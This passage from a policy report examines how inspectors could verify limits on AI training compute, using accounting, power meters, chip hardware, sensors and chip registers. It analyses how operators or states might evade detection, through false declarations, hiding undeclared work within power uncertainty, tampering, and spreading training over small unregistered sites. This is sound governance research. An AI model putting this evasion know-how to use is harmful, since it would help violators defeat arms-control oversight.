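| Nothing | 3.6 | 40 per cent | 5×10^24 |
| Customer service could have run at 12 per cent | 7.8 | 40 per cent | 1.1×10^25 |
| Training could have run at 45 per cent | 8.4 | 45 per cent | 1.3×10^25 |
| Training could have run at 50 per cent | 12.2 | 50 per cent | 2.2×10^25 |
| Training did not recompute anything | 14.4 | 53 per cent | 2.7×10^25 |

In the last row, the operator falsely claims to have recomputed intermediate results, which would have taken 8 operations for every 6 useful ones. Training actually took three-quarters of the declared time, which frees 10.8 million chip-hours, three times the original gap.

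The original 3.6 million chip-hours would be enough for 10^25 FLOP if the undeclared work ran in 8-bit arithmetic.

These errors are all small compared with those in outside estimates, where being within a factor of 3 counts as good. But inspectors calculate unexplained compute by subtracting verified work from the total, so an error of a few per cent in the verified work can change the remainder several-fold. Re-running the work helps, because inspectors can time it as well as check its results, but only if their computers resemble the operator's. Baker and colleagues list calculating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster as an unsolved research problem.

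### Using power as a check on the total

Every operation takes energy, so a power meter offers a separate check on how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a perfect meter could fail to rule out. They assumed that the declared work really ran. The limit follows from two uncertainties:

undeclared operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per undeclared operation

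In tests, an Nvidia A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per 16-bit operation, depending mainly on the numbers it was multiplying. If the declared work runs at 42 per cent of the chip's peak speed, that range makes its power use uncertain by about 143 watts. Overhead, the power the chip draws when it is not computing, adds another 41 watts of uncertainty, for a total of 184 watts. The undeclared operations that used the least energy took about 0.51 trillionths of a joule each, so 184 watts could power 3.6×10^14 of them a second.

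That is 1.16 times the A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The result can exceed 1 because the undeclared operations are in 8-bit, which the chip runs up to twice as fast. This is a worst case that may not be achievable, since it sets every uncertain quantity to the value that allows the most undeclared work. In a physical test, however, the researchers ran undeclared operations worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising its total energy use above what the declared work could explain. The most undeclared work that an energy meter alone could miss is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

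Inspectors can lower the limit if they know more. The last column applies the A100 results to the example's 100,000 H100s to give a sense of scale. Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and do not offer a version for a whole site.

| What inspectors know, cumulatively | Limit, as a share of peak capacity | 100,000 H100s over 30 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.0×10^26 |
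| Energy use of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 8.7×10^25 |
| Undeclared work resembles two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 | 1.8×10^25 |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.5×10^25 |

Even the last row is three times the 5×10^24 in the original accounts. The second row also requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and so its energy use. Nobody has a deployable way to observe clock speed from outside the chip, and without it the limit stays at about 1. The third row makes a big difference because the operations that used the least energy in the test did nothing useful, while the two measured workloads used at least five times as much energy per operation. But the third row depends on an assumption about what a violator would want to run, which inspectors couldn't confirm with a meter.

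Power readings can therefore support the accounts but cannot replace the declarations and re-runs.

### Which evidence exists today

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own for all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart review many of the same methods but emphasise physical inspections more, which they think can often replace technology that isn't ready. Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative.

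| Evidence | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | In use now |
| Inspections and cameras | Which chips are where | Could start now, given access |
| Staff and intelligence agencies | Anything that people involved know | Available now, reliability unclear |
| Site power meters | Whether a large load is running | In use now, but recognising AI training needs more work |
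| Network taps | What data passes between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Re-running on trusted computers | Whether declared work is genuine | Needs research and new facilities |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations a chip performed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

With current methods, inspectors can establish where chips are and roughly how busy they are, but can learn little about what the chips compute. Ansari likewise finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Billing records come closest to a ready-made account of compute use, since cloud providers already log chip-hours, chip types and network use for each customer. But each set of records covers only one provider, and where a developer owns its chips, the records would come from the company under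 inspection.

Staff could provide some of the missing information, because a frontier model takes many people to build. OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A government determined to break an agreement would involve far fewer people and watch them closely, and Baker and colleagues expect the number of people needed to fall as AI takes over more of the work. They suggest giving staff regular private meetings with inspectors, and showing staff some of their employer's declarations so that they can recognise false ones.

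Scher and Thiergart also favour a method that would leave inspectors less to verify. An operator could put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. Each group could still answer customers' text queries, which need little data, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Existing technology would need only minor changes, and inspectors would not have to read any code. The operator could give less detailed accounts of these chips, but would lose the flexibility to move them between serving and training.

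### Chips that report on themselves

The most complete evidence would come from the chips. An H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and the operator's software can access them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and everything outside, so it could log all data and instructions passing in either direction. The guarantee processors in a cluster would combine their records and sign a single statement, for example that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train. Inspectors could check the signature without learning the exact total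 or anything about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key needed to sign such statements, and it could destroy the chip.

A system like this would replace most of the accounting steps, because the chips themselves would record the compute used. It could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues describe versions that would halt a training run above a set size, or that would stop working without a software update about every three months. Governments might hesitate to install hardware that others could use to shut down their data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that any change to the rules could require the consent of several states.

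Estimates of how long this would take differ. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Ansari estimates up to eight years for on-chip counters, including the time for new chips to replace old ones. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Being able to use existing chips matters because replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia has since sold several times that much computing power.

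### Two recent sensor studies

Inspectors who install their own sensors do not have to trust the operator's chips. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether such sensors can recognise training, one at data-centre scale and one on a single chip.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of a large training run in a datacentre's power use. During training, the chips compute together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, and power use rises and falls with each cycle. Serving customers doesn't produce such a steady rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar that follows a slowly changing frequency.

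They tested it on simulated five-minute power readings. In half the simulations a large training run dominated the site, and in the other half serving customers did. Smaller training jobs ran in the background of both. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of readings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted by an amount at which the new method still detected every run.

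The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Hourly electricity records would therefore be useless for this, but suitable meters would not be unusual.

The main weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. They took their model of training power from published work on electricity grids, but built their own model of the power used to serve customers and did not check it against real readings. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent also means about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Combining a day's readings reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, though false alarms at a real site may be less independent of each other than in the simulation.

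In the study's main test, the dominant run took 90 per cent of the power, but the method still worked when that share fell to 20 per cent, the lowest the researchers tried. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days would take less than 5 per cent of the power at a one-gigawatt site, so the study gives no evidence that a meter on the whole site would detect it. The method also can't measure a run's compute. It detects only the rhythm of training, and some other work has a similar rhythm.

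The November study used real measurements but on a much smaller scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson taught a detector to recognise only the declared work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle), not training, and it raised an alarm at anything else. This suits compute accounting well, because operators have to declare everything they run.

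On a separate test day, Kimpson mixed short bursts of training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, into the declared work. The detector caught all 188 bursts that counted, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for almost all of those 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms in the half hour or so it spent generating text, but the true rate during such work could still be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips, if each had its own detector. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating, which the study did not test.

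The declared work was also far simpler than a real company's, since it came from one model with 168 million parameters, smaller than the transformer described in 2017. A company serving many models would have to record examples of every kind of work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the examples, the detector was in alarm for nearly all the time the chip was idle. A detector based on examples from one session flagged 29 per cent of ordinary text generation on other days. Bad examples can also stop the detector from raising alarms at all, so Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with known training. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, because the detector reacted in the same way to training and to ordinary non-AI computation.

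Two earlier studies make the basic result more credible. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second samples of the current in one H200, covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) achieved about 98 per cent accuracy using readings that the chips already report. Their method needs no new equipment and worked on nine types of chip, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. In this research, attempts to disguise training usually had little effect on detection, but a few reduced it sharply.

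All these chip-level results come from cooperative laboratories, and none shows that a sensor can measure how much training took place. For now, sensors are better suited to helping inspectors choose which declared workloads to re-run than to checking that all compute has been accounted for.

### Secrecy and tampering

To re-run declared work, inspectors need the code, data and model weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and no government would hand them to a rival. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that the two sides control jointly. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the chips, so it could rely on the results. The inspected side would control the building and everything leaving it, including data, equipment and people.

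The inspected side could then limit how much information gets out. A pass or fail for each of 10,000 segments takes 1,250 bytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B fill about 405 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so a thief could not smuggle them out in the test results. It is harder to ensure that information cannot leak in other ways, such as through radio signals from the equipment or a bribed technician. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

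Some chips already have a feature, called Confidential Computing, that lets them run a program on encrypted data without revealing the data to the chip's operator. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Confidential Computing could reduce the need for trusted clusters, but only if the chip's protections are strong enough to withstand an attack by a government.

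Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that even small disclosures may cause disputes. A register of chips would also show rivals where to aim in a war. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

Inspectors' sensors could also threaten secrecy if someone built spying equipment into them. The proposed solution is for all sides to use the same simple, published designs. The inspected side could scan every device, take some apart at random, and keep all of them off the internet.

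The opposite worry is that the inspected side would tamper with the equipment. This is most serious for security features inside chips, which have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported in its own and AMD's security technology in 2024. Manufacturers can't repair many such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. A government also may not trust a chip that its rival's companies designed.

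Ansari argues that verification equipment only needs to reveal tampering, not prevent it, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use for seals and cameras. An operator that opened a meter would have to explain the broken seal. This works only if inspectors visit often enough to find the damage before a violation is complete. The site in the example could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, so with yearly visits, inspectors might not find the broken seal until 11 months after the run ended.

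Using several kinds of evidence also makes tampering harder. If three methods each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one detected it would be 87.5 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, and add that one layer might expose people who help to defeat another. But independence is doubtful where methods rely on the same information. For example, if the register omits a cluster, billing records, site meters and re-runs based on that register will all miss it.

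## Does verification still work if a run is small or spread over many sites?

Compute accounting puts an upper bound on what a developer could have done with registered chips. It doesn't cover unregistered chips, so it works only if those are too few or too scattered to train a dangerous model. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train suggests that fewer chips may be enough. New training methods also make it easier to combine scattered chips.

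### What Plan A assumes about hidden chips

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. The two governments would control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could audit.

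Developers would also publish almost all their research, including new training methods. The plan assumes that these methods would reach any secret project, so it aims for most progress to come from larger runs on monitored chips, which a secret project could not copy. It treats poor regulation as a bigger danger than secret projects, and publication is meant to help outsiders check developers' safety claims.

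Plan A's main assumption is that governments will trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text. By the plan's calculation, a government that hid the other 1.5 per cent and trained the most dangerous AI it could would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander adds that a deal based on tracing chips becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers.

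The 98.5 per cent figure may be optimistic. Alexander expects investigators to find chips outside the giant data centres through chipmakers' customer records. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Customer records would not show where the smuggled chips went, so China would have to declare them.

### Does Anthropic's disclosure undermine the plan?

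backslashN argued that Plan A can safely publish new methods only while every cluster able to exploit them is monitored. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored chips may soon be enough, or may be enough already.

A government's secret project could already carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If it hid 1.5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would have 300,000, enough to finish the run in about ten days. Even 30,000 would need only about three months. The decade in Plan A therefore depends on the hidden project needing much more capable models than today's and having few chips for the research that leads to them, rather than on a run of that size being out of reach.

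Nesov replied to backslashN that the threat depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov assumed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then cut the compute needed to a third. Both figures are guesses. If they are right, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. Running 10^26 FLOP would take 8,000 H100s a year, which would be hard for a small group but not for a government with 300,000 hidden chips.

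Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew a narrower conclusion, that secret projects are easier than the plan assumes and so the pause can't last as long. How much shorter it would be depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose a hidden project has a fixed stock of chips and must wait for better methods before it can train a dangerous model. If the model turns out to need a quarter of the expected compute, and efficiency improves by 50 per cent a year, the wait is 3.4 years shorter. With sixfold annual improvement, it is only nine months shorter, but the whole wait would be much shorter too.

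The disclosure also makes publishing methods look riskier. If better methods produced most of the recent progress, publishing them gives a hidden project more of what it needs. The project could also skip many experiments, which matters because final runs take only a small share of research spending on compute. The plan's very rough guess is that two-thirds of the progress in methods would leak. The rest includes improvements that are hard to pass on in a paper, such as very large datasets.

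### Training at many small sites

Anthropic's disclosure barely affects some proposals because their limits are so low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning pre-training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Anthropic's ceiling. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 8×10^23 FLOP in two years, so one unregistered cluster could not quite reach the limit in that time.

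Several small sites could together carry out a large training run. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally combines its changes with the others', so ordinary internet connections can be enough. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) asked whether a well-funded developer could use this method to exceed compute thresholds without any site large enough to register, even while authorities were actively looking for it.

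Rahman's model applies two discounts to the arithmetic the chips perform:

single-site equivalent = operations performed × distribution efficiency

quality-adjusted compute = single-site equivalent × model-size factor

Distribution efficiency falls as the number of model copies grows, mainly because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The model-size factor reflects the limited memory at each site, which may force a developer to overtrain a smaller model.

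The table gives the cheapest arrangements Rahman found. For comparison, the fourth column gives the estimated cost of the same compute at one site over the same 740 days, using H100s at Rahman's prices and 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Single-site equivalent (FLOP) | Small sites | Hardware cost | Cost at one site | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3×10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | 1.3×10^24 |
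| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | $10 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | $38 million | 1.2×10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $100 million | 2.1×10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold on hardware that no proposed register would cover. That is true of the FLOP count, but spreading the run makes it about 1.2 times as expensive in the table's first row and 38 times as expensive in the last. The $3.8 billion would also produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which would need about $21 million of hardware at one site. If dangerous abilities need 10^26 FLOP of efficient training, as Nesov guesses, even the largest arrangement in the table falls well short.

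Spreading a large run over many sites is so expensive partly because even small sites would have to register. Rahman finds that costs rise much less if each site can be larger. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 creates a register of chips, so a developer doesn't need to pay these costs to stay off one.

The evidence is also much stronger for the first row than the last. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half of 10^24 but only a two-hundredth of 10^26. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. The estimates also assume plenty of fresh training text and no delays from slow or broken sites, and both assumptions favour the evader. But the methods are improving. The sites in the largest run compressed their updates 146-fold with little loss of quality, whereas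 Rahman had originally assumed 16-fold.

The 740 days also depend on the agreement, because the pace of progress determines how long a run is worth continuing:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in methods + growth in spending)

Using continuous annual growth rates, Rahman estimates that a training run remains worthwhile for up to about four and a half months at today's pace of progress, and up to 740 days under a strict agreement. By slowing progress, the agreement would make slow, secret runs more worthwhile. Rahman finds that even six-month runs could exceed the thresholds, and insiders and inspectors would have less time to expose them.

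### How a lower limit enlarges the register

At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs about 1.25×10^22 FLOP in a year. If no unregistered site may be able to exceed the limit by itself within a year, then:

largest unregistered site = training limit ÷ 1.25×10^22

In a hypothetical country with a million H100s, 30 sites have 30,000 chips each, 20 have 3,000, 100 have 250, 250 have 40, and 1,000 have five.

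| Training limit (FLOP) | Largest unregistered site | Chips registered | Sites registered | Yearly capacity of all unregistered chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 8,000 chips | 900,000 | 30 | 1.2×10^27 |
| 10^25 | 800 chips | 960,000 | 50 | 5×10^26 |
| 10^24 | 80 chips | 985,000 | 150 | 1.9×10^26 |
| 10^24, with the 16-chip rule | 16 chips | 995,000 | 400 | 6×10^25 |

Lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 adds 85,000 chips (9 per cent) to the register but multiplies the number of sites by five. The 16-chip rule adds only 10,000 more chips but 250 more sites.

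The last column shows why a limit on site size isn't enough. In every row, the unregistered chips could together perform at least 12 times the permitted amount of training in a year, ignoring any losses from spreading the work across sites. These chips would normally belong to many owners, so a violator would have to gain control of enough of them. Inspectors therefore need to know who controls the chips as well as how many are in each building. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly recommended tracking chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. They warned that sites of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so even fairly small data centres might need monitoring.

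As training methods improve, the register would have to cover smaller sites. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls tenfold, the largest site that can go unregistered has to shrink tenfold too. A tenfold fall would take 5.7 years at the 50 per cent annual improvement that Rahman assumes under a strict agreement, or 15 months if methods improved sixfold a year.

### Finding a run that the register misses

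Rahman considers the most effective countermeasures to be chip tracking, reporting by insiders, limits on unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work. Chip tracking is particularly useful because a distributed run needs more chips than a concentrated one. If most chips reported their location, a large group that stopped reporting would be a warning sign. Limits on unregistered hardware should cover memory as well as speed, because memory restricts how large a model each site can train.

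Financial investigators could look for the hardware purchases. A buyer assembling $3.8 billion of hardware would need many suppliers, payments and staff, any of which could expose the project, but a $1.6 million purchase would look like an ordinary small business's. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic or restricting connection speeds to help little, since a distributed run can work over an ordinary household connection.

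Random inspections also work better against widely spread runs. Suppose inspectors visit 25 of the imaginary country's 250 sites with 40 chips. If a secret run uses 34 of those sites, they have about a 98 per cent chance of visiting at least one. If it uses two, the chance is 19 per cent. They would still have to recognise what they found, and Rahman warns that a regulator might be unable to prove that a site belonged to a larger run.

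### What wider coverage costs

Verification is relatively cheap at the largest sites. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. Verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The remaining chips cost far more per chip to check. If a visit costs the same everywhere, inspecting a 40-chip site costs 750 times as much per chip as inspecting one with 30,000.

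Wider coverage also affects more people. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to the worry that people would need a licence for a phone or laptop by saying that Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which it prices at $40,000. It adds that combining hundreds of weaker chips to match one H100 is very inefficient. But price is a poor guide to which chips matter. The older A100 is about a third as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and Rahman prices it at $7,000. A useful register would have to include such chips, and a 16-chip limit would cover a university department with three of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers.

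That burden is hard to justify if dangerous models need 10^26 FLOP. A secret run would then need thousands of chips, so governments could register only sites with a few hundred chips or more, trace large purchases and spot-check smaller owners. The case for registering almost every owner is much stronger if 10^24 FLOP is enough, but a register is least reliable at that level. Even with the 16-chip rule, the imaginary country has 5,000 unregistered chips, and a violator would need only 32 of them.
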